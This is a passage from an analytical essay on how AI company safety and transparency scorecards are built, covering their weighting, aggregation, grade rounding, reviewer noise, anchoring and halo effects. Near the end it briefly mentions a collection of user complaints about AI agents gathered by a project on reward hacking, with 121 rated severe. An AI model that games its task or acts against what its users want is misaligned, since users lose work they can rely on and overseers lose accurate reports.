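Changing the criteria also makes it hard to tell whether companies have improved. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40.69 in 2025, when Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. The new indicators cover topics such as synthetic training data, plans for future models and the largest government contracts.

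Some changes made points harder to earn, but others made them easier to earn. For example, companies now have to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data. They can also earn a point by saying that they lack the information and naming the supplier that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy a training run used.

The index also scored different companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged about 22 points, while the other nine companies averaged about 49. Adding the four newcomers accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall. The other half isn't a clean measure of change either, because it includes the effect of companies that left the index.

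Among the companies in both editions, Wan and colleagues list six whose scores fell:

| Company | Change from 2024 to 2025 | Sent its own report in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | −37 | No |
| Meta | −29 | Yes |
| OpenAI | −14 | Yes |
| Google | −6 | Yes |
| Anthropic | −5 | No |
| Amazon | −2 | Yes |

Mistral and Meta account for 66 of the 93 points lost. Mistral may have lost points partly because it chose not to send a report, but Meta did send one.

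Some of the decline occurred because companies disclosed less. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its model's training. In 2025 it disclosed none of these, although the index still included them. Fewer companies also described the stages of training, although the indicators on that topic had changed little.

Familiarity with the questions may explain another part of the 2025 decline. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 indicators, and the average score rose from 37 to 58 after companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. When the researchers replaced most of the questions in 2025, they removed some of the benefit of that preparation. The nine unchanged indicators are too few to establish a trend, so someone would have to score the 2025 disclosures against the 2024 indicators to distinguish a real loss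 of transparency from the effect of a harder or less familiar test.

### Equal, expert-set and discretionary weights

After choosing the criteria, a scorecard's makers can weight them equally, weight them by their own judgment, or let each rater set the weights.

The transparency index weights all indicators equally, which avoids arguments about importance but makes topics with more indicators count for more. The 2025 edition has twelve indicators on how companies acquire data, five on risks and three on accountability, so data acquisition counts four times as much as accountability. Splitting an indicator in two would double the weight of whatever it measures.

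Stelling and colleagues set SaferAI's weights by their own assessment of each criterion's importance. Because they publish these weights, readers who disagree can try others. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34 percent to 33 when all four parts of the rating count equally. Suppose that governance, Anthropic's best part, counted for 15 percent instead of 25 and the other three parts shared the rest equally:

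Anthropic: 0.283 × (26 + 21 + 41) + 0.15 × 49 ≈ 32.3

OpenAI: 0.283 × (32 + 28 + 38) + 0.15 × 35 ≈ 33.0

OpenAI would then come first. Since 15 percent is also a defensible weight for governance, readers should treat the two frameworks as tied.

The *AI Safety Index* gives reviewers discretion to respond to facts that a fixed formula would underrate, but they may also apply different weights to different companies. In the July 2026 edition, reviewers explicitly weighed military work only for Anthropic, although OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also reversed earlier bans on military use, and xAI and Mistral were seeking defense partnerships. Anthropic still got the best grade for current harms, a B-, but its competitors may have escaped criticism for similar conduct.

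The best-known argument for equal weights is in the psychologist Robyn Dawes's 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Dawes looked at predictions of outcomes such as students' performance in graduate school. Statisticians can calculate the weights that best fit past cases, but in a small sample those weights partly fit chance patterns that do not recur in new cases. Dawes found that adding up the predictors with equal weights often worked about as well as using the fitted weights, and better than experts' overall judgments.

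His argument partly applies to AI scorecards. They cover few companies and have no agreed measure of harm to fit weights to, so complicated weights are unlikely to beat equal ones. But it depends on someone having already picked relevant predictors and knowing which direction is good, which isn't always true here. For example, one scorecard rewards releasing a model openly and another discourages it, and equal weights don't determine whether open release should add or subtract points.

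### Why equal weights do not give equal influence

Dawes also put the predictors on a common scale before adding them. Without that step, a criterion on which companies differ a lot affects the ranking more than one on which they are similar. For example, if every company got a D for existential safety, that domain could not affect the ranking, whatever its weight.

Correlations between criteria also affect how much each one influences the result. When companies that do well on one criterion also do well on the others, the criteria push the same companies up or down. A criterion that goes against the rest is partly cancelled out. In a 2013 paper, *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, the statisticians Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli measured how much of the variation in an overall score each component could account for. In six indices, including the UN's Human Development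 Index and two university rankings, a component's stated weight often differed greatly from its actual importance. Sometimes, because of the correlations, no set of weights could give the components their intended importance.

A simpler calculation shows the same problem in the July 2026 *AI Safety Index*. It divides the differences between companies' overall scores among the six domains:

share of influence = weight × covariance of the domain with the overall score ÷ variance of the overall score

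The covariance is large when a domain's grades vary widely and rise and fall with the overall score. Converting the published letter grades into numbers gives these shares:

| Domain | Range of grades | Stated weight | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | F to B | 16.7% | 19.8% |
| Risk assessment | F to C+ | 16.7% | 18.9% |
| Information sharing | D- to B+ | 16.7% | 18.5% |
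| Safety frameworks | F to B- | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| Current harms | F to B- | 16.7% | 14.6% |
| Existential safety | F to D+ | 16.7% | 10.7% |

Existential safety has little more than half the influence of governance, because nearly all its grades are close together at the bottom of the scale. Grades for current harms and safety frameworks are about equally spread out, but current harms has less influence because its grades follow those in the other domains less closely. For example, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai do fairly well on current harms and poorly elsewhere. The shares are approximate because the letter grades don't show exact scores.

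Overlapping criteria can further increase a topic's influence on the result. The index has a domain for safety frameworks, but it also records, under information sharing, whether companies signed the 2024 Seoul commitments and published the framework they had promised. A company without a framework can therefore lose credit twice.

Letter grades for information sharing track the overall scores more closely than grades for any other criterion. Across the nine companies, the correlation is about 0.98, compared with 0.82 for current harms. This may be because companies that share more are also more careful, or because reviewers can give credit only for what they can see.

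### Which ranks survive a change of weights?

The order of the top three companies in July 2026 hardly depends on the weights. Anthropic's letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's. If one company does at least as well as another on every criterion, no set of weights can reverse their order.

Anthropic scores higher than OpenAI in every domain except risk assessment, where both have a C+ but OpenAI's underlying score is higher. A C+ covers scores from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead there must be smaller than 0.4. Anthropic leads the other five domains by about half a point on average. If those five shared the remaining weight equally, risk assessment would have to count for more than half of the total to put OpenAI first.

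Meta's fourth place is less secure. It has a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have a C-. Both would overtake Meta if current harms made up somewhere between 40 and 50 percent of the overall grade, depending on the hidden decimals. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might reasonably give current harms that much weight.

The next three companies have uneven records, so their order depends much more on the weights. With equal weights, Z.ai has 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and xAI 0.65. Consider a reader who cares only about how companies test for severe risks and plan to manage them. That reader might give half the weight to risk assessment, where xAI has a D- (0.7) and the other two have an F (0), and half to safety frameworks, where xAI has a D (1.0) and the others have a D- (0.7):

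xAI: 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.85

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

This moves xAI from last of the three to first. Rounding can't have caused the reversal. An F can stand for a score of almost 0.7 and a D- for almost 1.0, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would stay below 0.85 even with those scores.

A smaller change might have the same effect. If the index dropped current harms and kept the other five domains equal, the overall scores and the domain letters imply these ranges:

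| Company | Published score | Score without current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 0.88 | 0.66 to 0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 0.64 to 0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 0.64 to 0.78 |

Any of the three could then come first. xAI would gain because the index would no longer count its F for current harms, which it got after reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to create sexual images of minors. Leaving out current harms would be hard to justify in a general safety ranking, but it could make sense in one that covers only how companies prepare for catastrophic risks.

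## How does the way scores are combined change grades and ranks?

After setting the criteria and their weights, a scorecard's makers have to choose a rule for combining the scores into one. The *AI Safety Index* uses averages throughout, but other common rules give different results for the same grades.

### Can a strong domain make up for a failing one?

An arithmetic mean lets a high score fully offset a low one. *Step 6 Aggregation methods*, a set of European Commission training slides (Caperna, 2023), compares three options on how "safe" and how "yummy" they are. The first scores 9 for safety and 2 for taste, the second 1 and 10, and the third 5 and 5. Their averages are 5.5, 5.5 and 5.0, so the tasty but unsafe option ranks above the balanced one.

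The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes a root, which is the square root for two scores and the sixth root for six:

√(9 × 2) ≈ 4.2

√(1 × 10) ≈ 3.2

√(5 × 5) = 5.0

The balanced option now comes first and the unsafe one last. The UN's Human Development Index uses this rule to combine health, education and income.

The median is the middle score, or the average of the two middle scores when there is an even number of scores. Under the lowest-score rule, a company gets its worst domain grade.

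If Anthropic's D+ for existential safety had been an F, the average of its six letter grades would have fallen from 2.55 to 2.33. The median would have stayed at 2.7, because the two middle grades would still have been B-. The geometric mean and the lowest score would have fallen to zero. With the median, a company can therefore fail one domain without lowering its overall grade, which is strange for a safety grade.

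These are the results of all four rules for the July 2026 letter grades, with F counted as zero:

| Company | Average | Median | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.55 | 2.70 | 2.45 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.15 | 2.05 | 1.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.87 | 1.0 |
| Meta | 1.05 | 1.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
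| xAI | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.23 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are lower than the published scores because the domain letter grades are rounded down. The averages also reverse the order of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, whose published scores are almost tied.

No rule changes the order of the top three. This fits the results of *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 methods on ten fictitious countries. Most methods ranked the countries similarly, and the differences mainly affected countries with uneven profiles.

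The geometric mean gives six of the nine companies a zero, because all six have an F for existential safety. Meta, which has five passing grades, therefore gets the same score as Mistral, which has one. Some of those zeros also result from counting every F as 0, when an F covers any score below 0.7. Mistral's published average of 0.33 would be impossible if all five of its Fs were scores of zero.

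One remedy is to replace each zero with a small positive number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organizations use AI models, uses one billionth. The number chosen greatly affects the score of a company with an F. Meta's geometric mean would be 0.80 if an F counted as 0.1, 0.54 if it counted as 0.01, and 0.04 if it counted as one billionth.

The rule for combining scores also affects how much each improvement raises a company's overall score. If Anthropic gained one point in any domain, its average would rise by 0.17. Its geometric mean would rise by 0.24 if the point came in existential safety, its weakest domain, but by only 0.11 if it came in information sharing, its strongest. A scorecard that used the geometric mean would give companies more reason to improve their weakest domains.

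Whether that is desirable depends on whether strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues compare the lowest-score rule to crop growth, which depends on the scarcest nutrient. The comparison arguably fits a company that is building systems it cannot control. It fits less well for a company far from building such systems, whose poor plan for controlling them may do little harm yet. The lowest-score rule also discards five of the six grades, so a mistake in one grade could decide the whole result. Publishing the average next to the lowest domain grade would avoid both problems.

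The same choice arises when combining reviewers' grades. Suppose five reviewers give a company C+, C+, C, C and F in one domain. The average is 1.72, a C-, while the median is a C. The median prevents one eccentric reviewer from lowering the company's grade, but it also discounts a reviewer who alone noticed a serious flaw.

### How grade boundaries turn small changes into large ones

The Future of Life Institute rounds overall scores down, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ rather than a B-, which starts at 2.7. Schools often do this, and the practice is defensible, but it has a large effect on the headlines.

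If the institute rounded to the nearest letter instead, six of the nine overall grades would be higher. Anthropic would get a B-, OpenAI a C+, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D, and xAI and DeepSeek a D-. Only Mistral would fail. The institute cites the three companies that fail under its current rounding, one each from the United States, China and Europe, as a sign that inadequate safety is a global problem. That conclusion may still hold, since a D- is also a poor grade, but whether a company from each region fails depends on the rounding.

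The Future of Life Institute's web page for the index lists values only for whole letter grades, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. Rounding scores down on that scale would give the top three companies a C, Meta a D and the other five an F.

Letter grades can be misleading about how much a company's score has changed. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI a C (2.10) in July 2025, a C+ (2.31) in December 2025 and a C (2.28) in July 2026. The rise of 0.21 and the fall of 0.03 each changed the grade by one step because both crossed the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 between the last two editions, more than twice as much as OpenAI's, but its grade stayed at C. The two companies now have the same grade, although their scores differ by 0.27, nine times the drop that lowered OpenAI from a C+ to a C.

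### How much of a score could be noise?

The institute doesn't publish how far apart its reviewers' grades were, so any estimate of the noise needs assumptions. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and their grades for a given company have a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the difference between a B- and a C.

This assumption is not extreme. Monitoring AI agents was one of the five research areas on which experts agreed most in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and their ratings of its importance still had a standard deviation of 0.71 on a five-point scale.

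If the reviewers' errors are independent, the overall score averages 4 × 6 = 24 separate errors:

typical error = 0.7 ÷ √24 ≈ 0.14

The difference between two such scores has a typical error of 0.14 × √2 ≈ 0.20. OpenAI's drop of 0.03 is about a seventh of that. One reviewer could have caused it by changing one domain grade from a B- to a C, since 0.7 ÷ 24 ≈ 0.03. The error may be smaller than 0.20, because six reviewers served on both panels and may have repeated their earlier judgments. But the reviewers would need to be remarkably consistent for a change of 0.03 to be distinguishable from noise.

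The gaps between companies are larger. Anthropic leads OpenAI by 0.38, nearly twice the typical error of a difference, so it would probably still lead with a different set of similar reviewers. OpenAI's lead over Google DeepMind is less certain. The assumed spread is too wide for companies near the bottom, because most reviewers must have given them an F or close to it.

Reviewers' errors may not be independent, however. Some people grade strictly in every domain and others leniently. If all of the 0.7-point spread came from such habits, and the seven reviewers each had about the same share of the grading, the 24 grades would contain only seven independent errors:

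typical error = 0.7 ÷ √7 ≈ 0.26

An error of that size in either direction could give OpenAI anything from a C to a C+, and Anthropic anything from a C+ to a B-. The leading companies' ranks are more dependable than their letter grades, because a reviewer who is strict with everyone lowers all the companies' scores in a domain by the same amount, which doesn't change their order.

Consistent strictness would also cancel out between editions if the panel stayed the same, but it didn't. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman were among the eight reviewers in December 2025 but not the seven in July 2026, when Robert Trager joined. If a new reviewer is half a point stricter than the other six, every company's score falls by about 0.5 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.07, more than twice OpenAI's drop. Applying the assumed 0.7-point spread to both panels gives the typical effect of replacing these members:

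0.7 × √(1/7² + 2/8² + 6 × (1/7 − 1/8)²) ≈ 0.16

The terms under the root represent the new reviewer, the two who left, and the six who stayed, whose scores each now count for a seventh of the result instead of an eighth.

Seven of the eight companies in both editions scored lower in July, and the average score across the eight fell by 0.16. A stricter panel, worse conduct or the two new criteria could each have caused the drop. Uniformly stricter grading cannot explain why Meta gained 0.22 while DeepSeek lost 0.55.

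### Multiplying importance by tractability

Ratings of interventions raise similar problems, often with fewer raters. O'Brien and colleagues ranked research areas by a "promise score," the average importance rating multiplied by the average tractability rating. They multiplied the averages to favor areas that did well on both. This gives the same ranking as the geometric mean.

The area in seventh place covers measures and tests for groups of interacting AI agents. Seven people rated it:

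4.43 × 4.14 ≈ 18.35

If one of them had rated its tractability one point lower, that average would have been 4.00:

4.43 × 4.00 ≈ 17.71

The next three areas scored 18.29, 18.06 and 18.00, so the seventh area would have dropped to tenth. If the same person had also rated its importance one point lower, it would have dropped to fourteenth. These scores don't justify a funder preferring the seventh area to the tenth.

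The published shortlist also doesn't follow its stated rule. O'Brien and colleagues say that it includes only areas that average at least 4 on both questions, but two of the 15 areas average 3.86 and 3.50 for tractability. Two areas that meet the standard are missing, one on communication between AI agents and one on aligning AI with diverse values. The shortlist is in fact the top 15 areas by promise score, so a funder who assumed it followed the stated rule would overlook two areas that qualify.

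The choice to multiply the average scores for importance and tractability matters most for areas where the two differ widely. Controlling access to model weights, which scored far higher for importance than for tractability, ranked 44th. It would have tied for 36th if the researchers had added the two averages. It would have ranked 48th if they had multiplied them but numbered the same answers from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5.

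### Are the steps between grades equal?

Respondents to that survey chose among answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree." These are ordered categories, so their order is known but the distances between them are not. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, explain that five such categories could just as well be numbered 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41. An average of the answers therefore depends on which numbers the researchers pick.

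Suppose that four experts rate two techniques. All four "agree" that the first would help. Three "strongly agree" that the second would help, and one "disagrees." With the usual numbers, the second technique wins:

first: (4 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4 = 4.00

second: (5 + 5 + 5 + 2) ÷ 4 = 4.25

If "strongly agree" is only half a step above "agree" and counts as 4.5, the second technique's average falls to 3.88 and the first ranks higher. The experts' answers don't determine which value for "strongly agree" is right.

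Researchers have argued for nearly a century about whether to average ratings given as categories. Syiem and Velloso report that some defend averaging across several related questions as robust enough in practice, while there is broader agreement that answers to a single question shouldn't be averaged. *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) takes a middle position and allows averaging once someone has argued for a particular way of turning the categories into numbers.

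The *AI Safety Index* converts letter grades to numbers using the American school scale. Most neighboring grades are 0.3 or 0.4 apart, but a D- is 0.7 above an F, so moving up from an F adds about twice as much as any other step. That may be reasonable for safety, since the first basic precautions might matter most, but the institute doesn't justify it in its account of the grading. Reviewers who know the scale may choose letters with the numbers in mind, which would make the averages easier to defend.

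The spacing between the letters' numerical values has little effect on the July 2026 ranking. When each company's six letters are sorted from best to worst, each of Anthropic's letters is at least as good as OpenAI's letter in the same position. The same is true of every pair of neighboring companies in the table of four rules above. Any set of numbers that gives better letters higher values would therefore produce the same order, apart from possible ties, though the overall scores and letters would change. This check can't cover the averaging of reviewers' grades within each domain.

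### When majorities run in a circle

Combining rankings instead of scores avoids the problem of spacing, because it uses only who is ahead of whom. It creates another problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. Suppose three reviewers rank three companies:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Reviewer 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Reviewer 3 | Z | X | Y |

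Two of the three reviewers rank company X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X. Whichever company the panel names as the safest, a majority ranks another one higher, even though each reviewer's own ranking is consistent.

Some rules can still produce a ranking from many such circles. The Copeland score subtracts the number of rivals that beat a company from the number it beats. The Kemeny–Young method picks the ranking that agrees with the most individual comparisons. Neither gives a single ranking here, because all three companies have a Copeland score of zero and three different rankings tie under Kemeny–Young. Perfect circles like this one should be uncommon. If three reviewers ranked three companies at random, they would produce one about 6 percent of the time, and reviewers who share some views would produce fewer.

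Comparing companies in pairs can change a ranking even when the results don't form a circle. If each domain of the July 2026 index counts as one vote, and domains where both companies have the same letter grade are skipped, xAI beats Z.ai by two votes to one. xAI has better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks and a worse one for current harms. Alibaba Cloud ties with xAI and also beats Z.ai, by one vote to none, so Z.ai falls from fifth place to seventh.

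The average ranks Z.ai above xAI because its lead on current harms, a C- against an F, is larger than xAI's two leads combined. A pairwise vote ignores the size of that lead. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues warn that a country can do terribly on one measure and still win most of its comparisons, and xAI loses only one vote to Z.ai for its F on current harms. Caperna adds that pairwise methods work poorly when there are few things to compare, which is a reason for caution with nine companies.

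## Do scale descriptions, earlier scores and reputations pull the ratings?

Every rule for combining grades takes the raters' choices as given, but something other than the evidence may have influenced those choices. Researchers use the word "anchor" for both a remedy and a cause of this problem. A scale anchor is a written description or example that defines a point on a scale, and it should bring raters' scores closer together. The anchoring effect occurs when a number seen earlier influences a later judgment, and it can move a whole panel away from the evidence.

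### How much does a described scale settle?

SaferAI's seven-point scale has a description for every score. Stelling and colleagues put the scores closer together at both ends of the scale because they think distinguishing no effort from almost none takes more precision than distinguishing two middling efforts. Each criterion also has a checklist of what a framework should contain.

The descriptions still overlap in the middle of the scale. A score of 25 percent means a company has "partially addressed" a criterion, while 50 percent means it has "moderately addressed" it and shows "partial implementation." A partial effort could fit either description. Three companies got 25 percent on the executive risk officer criterion because their frameworks mention a related role without describing it in detail. A stricter rater could also have chosen 10 percent, which is for a minimal reference with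 almost no details.

One such choice can matter. On a criterion that counts for 5 percent of the total, moving from 25 to 50 percent adds:

0.05 × (50 − 25) = 1.25 points

That is more than the one point that separates Anthropic from OpenAI, or Meta from Google DeepMind.

The absolute grading scales of the *AI Safety Index* leave graders more room for judgment because one letter covers a whole domain. Graders can't tell from the description of a C whether good external testing makes up for a missing audit. The evidence sheets also show the companies side by side, which encourages graders to compare them. The Future of Life Institute lists relevant European and American legal requirements next to the indicators, but only as context, not as grade thresholds.

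More detailed descriptions may help less than expected. In 1963, the psychologists Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall had head nurses write examples of behavior to mark the points on scales for rating other nurses. A 1975 review by Donald Schwab, Herbert Heneman and Thomas DeCotiis found little evidence that scales built this way worked better than simpler ones.

### Having every rater grade the same invented company

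Survey researchers have another way to deal with raters who apply different standards. In a 2004 paper, the political scientist Gary King and colleagues asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say, although only Mexico had competitive national elections.

King and colleagues had also asked everyone to rate short descriptions of invented people, called anchoring vignettes. One described a man who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote and suffers in silence. When the researchers compared each respondent's self-rating with that respondent's ratings of the invented people, the order of the two countries reversed. The Chinese respondents had apparently used a lower standard for what counts as having a say.

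The same method could work for company grades. Suppose two reviewers grade one real company and two invented ones:

| | Weaker invented company | Real company | Stronger invented company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict reviewer | D | C | B- |
| Lenient reviewer | C | B | A- |

The reviewers' grades for the real company differ by a full letter, but both reviewers rank it between the invented ones. The simplest version of the method uses only that ranking and ignores the letter grades. If the December 2025 and July 2026 panels of the *AI Safety Index* had both graded the same invented companies, readers could better judge whether scores fell because the second panel was stricter.

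The correction works only if each rater applies the same standard to invented and real cases, and all raters understand the invented cases in the same way. Teresa Bago d'Uva and colleagues tested both conditions in 2011 with older people in England who had rated their own health, and found evidence against each. On an AI panel, a machine-learning specialist and a governance specialist might imagine different companies from the same description. Invented cases also can't correct for favoritism, since a reviewer may give a famous company the benefit of the doubt but not an invented one. None of the four company scorecards reports using invented cases.

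### The pull of an earlier number

In the best-known experiment on the anchoring effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune that the researchers had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They said whether African countries' share of United Nations membership was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the share. The median estimate was 25 percent among those who saw a 10 and 45 percent among those who saw a 65. The estimates therefore moved by 36 percent of the gap between two meaningless numbers:

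(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) ≈ 0.36

This result has replicated well. In 2014, Richard Klein and colleagues asked more than 6,000 people in 36 samples four similar questions and found strong effects on all four. The effect is less reliable when people only see a number and don't compare anything with it. David Shanks and colleagues reported in 2020, for example, that a number in a restaurant's name had little or no influence on what people expected to pay there.

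Expertise doesn't seem to fully protect people from being influenced by a number they have seen. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had real estate agents tour a house and read a packet of information about it, with different asking prices in different packets. Agents who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, while those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The difference between the valuations was about 41 percent of the difference between the asking prices. The sample was small, but scorecard reviewers do a similar task, since they are also experts who assess a long file with a number in mind.

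None of the four company scorecards reports testing its raters for anchoring, so any concern about it has to rest on these other experiments and on how the scorecards work. The *AI Safety Index* is the most exposed. Its past grades are public, and six of its seven reviewers in July 2026 had served on the previous panel. Suppose that a company had a C (2.0) last time and now deserves a D (1.0). If the old grade has 40 percent of the influence, roughly as in the real estate study, the new one will be:

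0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 2.0 = 1.4

That is a D+, so the company's decline would look smaller than it was.

Unlike a number from a wheel of fortune, an earlier grade is informative. If little has changed at a company, a reviewer is right to start from the last grade. But the new grade is then not an independent measurement, and its similarity to the old one is weak evidence of reliability.

We can't tell from the index's scores whether this has happened. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Anthropic 2.64, and the next two editions gave it 2.67 and 2.66. These scores are surprisingly close, given that the institute changed some of the indicators and reviewers. Reviewers may have remembered the earlier grade, or they may have applied the same standards to a company that had changed little. But DeepSeek's score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back down to 0.47,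 so earlier grades can't have influenced the reviewers very strongly.

Reviewers may also have seen someone else's scores. In July 2025, the index's evidence on safety frameworks included SaferAI's percentage scores. The index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C in that domain, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI a D+. SaferAI's later paper splits the five companies into the same two groups. In December, when the panel did its own scoring, Google DeepMind rose to a C+ and Meta stayed at a D+. We would expect this pattern if SaferAI's scores had influenced the July grades. But the panel may simply have trusted the specialists, and Google DeepMind had revised its framework by December.

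The wording of evidence can have a similar influence. The July 2025 evidence sheets described the level of detail in companies' reports on dangerous capabilities as low, moderate or high, using the institute's own definitions. These labels probably helped reviewers who didn't have time to read a 122-page model card, but they also meant that the staff had made part of the judgment before the panel began.

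### Does a company's reputation spread across its grades?

The halo effect occurs when a general impression influences ratings that should be separate. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were more closely related than seemed plausible.

Thorndike had only correlations, but later researchers ran experiments. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed 118 students a videotaped interview with a college instructor who spoke with a European accent. He was warm in one version and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version mostly found his appearance, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version mostly found them irritating. The students generally denied that liking or disliking him had affected these ratings. Christopher Wetzel and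 colleagues found the effect again in 1981, even among participants they had warned about it.

Two more recent experiments are closer to what scorecard reviewers do. John Malouff and colleagues (2013) had 159 university teachers grade either a good or a poor oral presentation by a student, and then an unrelated piece of written work that was the same for everyone. Those who had seen the good presentation gave the writing higher grades. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) sent reviewers a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known researcher, and varied whose name appeared on it. Rejection was recommended by 23 percent of reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 48 percent of those who saw no name, and 65 percent of those who saw only the little-known researcher's name.

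AI scorecards show raters the companies' names, and most raters will already have opinions of those companies. For example, Meta's record on children's safety is a fair reason to lower its grade for current harms, but it would distort the ratings if it also lowered Meta's grade for testing models for dangerous capabilities. None of the scorecards reports a test for this kind of distortion either.

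The domain grades in the July 2026 index rise and fall together. Across the nine companies, the correlation between two domains averages about 0.85, and ranges from 0.60 for risk assessment and current harms to 0.97 for existential safety and information sharing. This alone doesn't prove a halo effect. A company with a large safety team can test its models, write a detailed framework and publish research, so it would deserve good grades in several domains. If a company discloses little, reviewers have little to credit in any domain.

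The four parts of SaferAI's ratings, which its researchers scored one criterion at a time, have a lower average correlation of about 0.60. Narrower questions may reduce the influence of raters' general impressions, but the two scorecards also cover different topics and companies. Some of the index's grades are evidence against a strong halo effect. In July 2025, it gave Anthropic an A- for governance and a D for existential safety, and xAI a C+ for information sharing and an F for risk assessment.

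To separate a halo effect from real similarity, researchers would have to show reviewers the same evidence under different names, as Huber and colleagues did. This would be hard with the leading AI companies, because experts could often recognize a company from the details of its models and policies.

### What happens when companies reply?

Companies can also influence their scores directly. In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, scores rose by an average of 9.71 points after companies replied to their provisional scores, many through long email exchanges and video meetings with Wan and colleagues. That is about one point for every two indicators on which a company updated its disclosures.

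Some of these points came from correcting mistakes, such as a document the scorers had missed, and others came from new disclosures. A few changes came from the team applying its criteria more consistently across companies. Some companies may also have persuaded the scorers to read an indicator more generously. The published average doesn't separate these causes.

Even when every correction is justified, replies can push scores too high, because companies have a reason to dispute points they wrongly lost but no reason to report points they wrongly got. Suppose a company deserves 40 points, and the scorers wrongly deny it five and wrongly award it five others. Its provisional score is still 40. If it gets the five missing points back and doesn't mention the other five, its final score will be 45. An equally transparent competitor with the same scoring errors stays at 40 if it doesn't reply.

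This could affect rankings. If Anthropic gained the average ten points by replying, its score would have been about 36 instead of 46 had it not replied, behind Google's 41 and Amazon's 39.

Companies that wrote their own reports also scored higher, averaging about 54 points, against 25 for the six whose reports the researchers compiled. Wan and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies can reveal information that outsiders could never find, and those that agree to write a report may be more open anyway. The first explanation seems important for the indicators on data, computing power and other inputs, since only companies that wrote their own reports earned any points on 59 percent of those indicators.

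To check the second explanation, the researchers looked at six indicators that a company can satisfy only by making something public, such as its model's weights or terms of use. Writing a report should make little difference to these. Companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 of the six points, compared with 3.5 for the others. On a 100-point scale, that is a gap of about 18 points:

(4.6 − 3.5) ÷ 6 × 100 ≈ 18

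If these six indicators were typical, general openness would explain about 18 points of the 29-point gap between the two groups, and the reports themselves about 11. Six indicators are too few for a firm estimate. Not every company that wrote a report scored well, and the group's high average comes largely from IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs.

Rewarding this effort is reasonable in a transparency index, because the public can read whatever a company adds. Wan and colleagues gave companies examples of satisfactory disclosures, and IBM matched the examples' format almost throughout. The examples anchor the scale for scorers and also show companies what to write. A company that copies the format but also supplies the requested facts has become more transparent.

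Giving companies credit for answering questions is harder to justify in a safety scorecard, because answering them doesn't make a model safer. Yet one reason the Future of Life Institute listed for OpenAI ranking ahead of Google DeepMind in July 2025 was that OpenAI had "engaged comprehensively" with its survey. The institute's method doesn't include a stage for companies to respond to draft grades. This protects reviewers from lobbying, but it also prevents a company from correcting a factual mistake in its evidence sheet before the panel's grades become public.

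## Do company grades predict what companies do?

No published study appears to compare AI companies' safety grades with what the companies or their models did afterward. Such a study would need grades from a known date and a later outcome measured by someone other than the graders. It would also need enough companies to tell a real relationship from luck, which may be the hardest requirement to meet.

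### Nine companies and few disasters

The July 2026 *AI Safety Index* graded nine companies. With so few, a rank correlation between grades and an outcome has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If the true correlation were 0.5, the grades would be quite useful, but a study of nine companies would get a significant result only about one time in five. Getting one four times in five would take about 30 companies. Adding the index's three earlier editions would help little, because they mostly graded the same companies.

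Severe harms are also rare. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* covers 3,607 user complaints about AI agents that the project Reward Hacking in the Wild collected. An AI classifier rated 121 of them as severe, but nobody has verified the reports. Even if all 121 were accurate and concerned the nine graded companies, there would be only about 13 per company.

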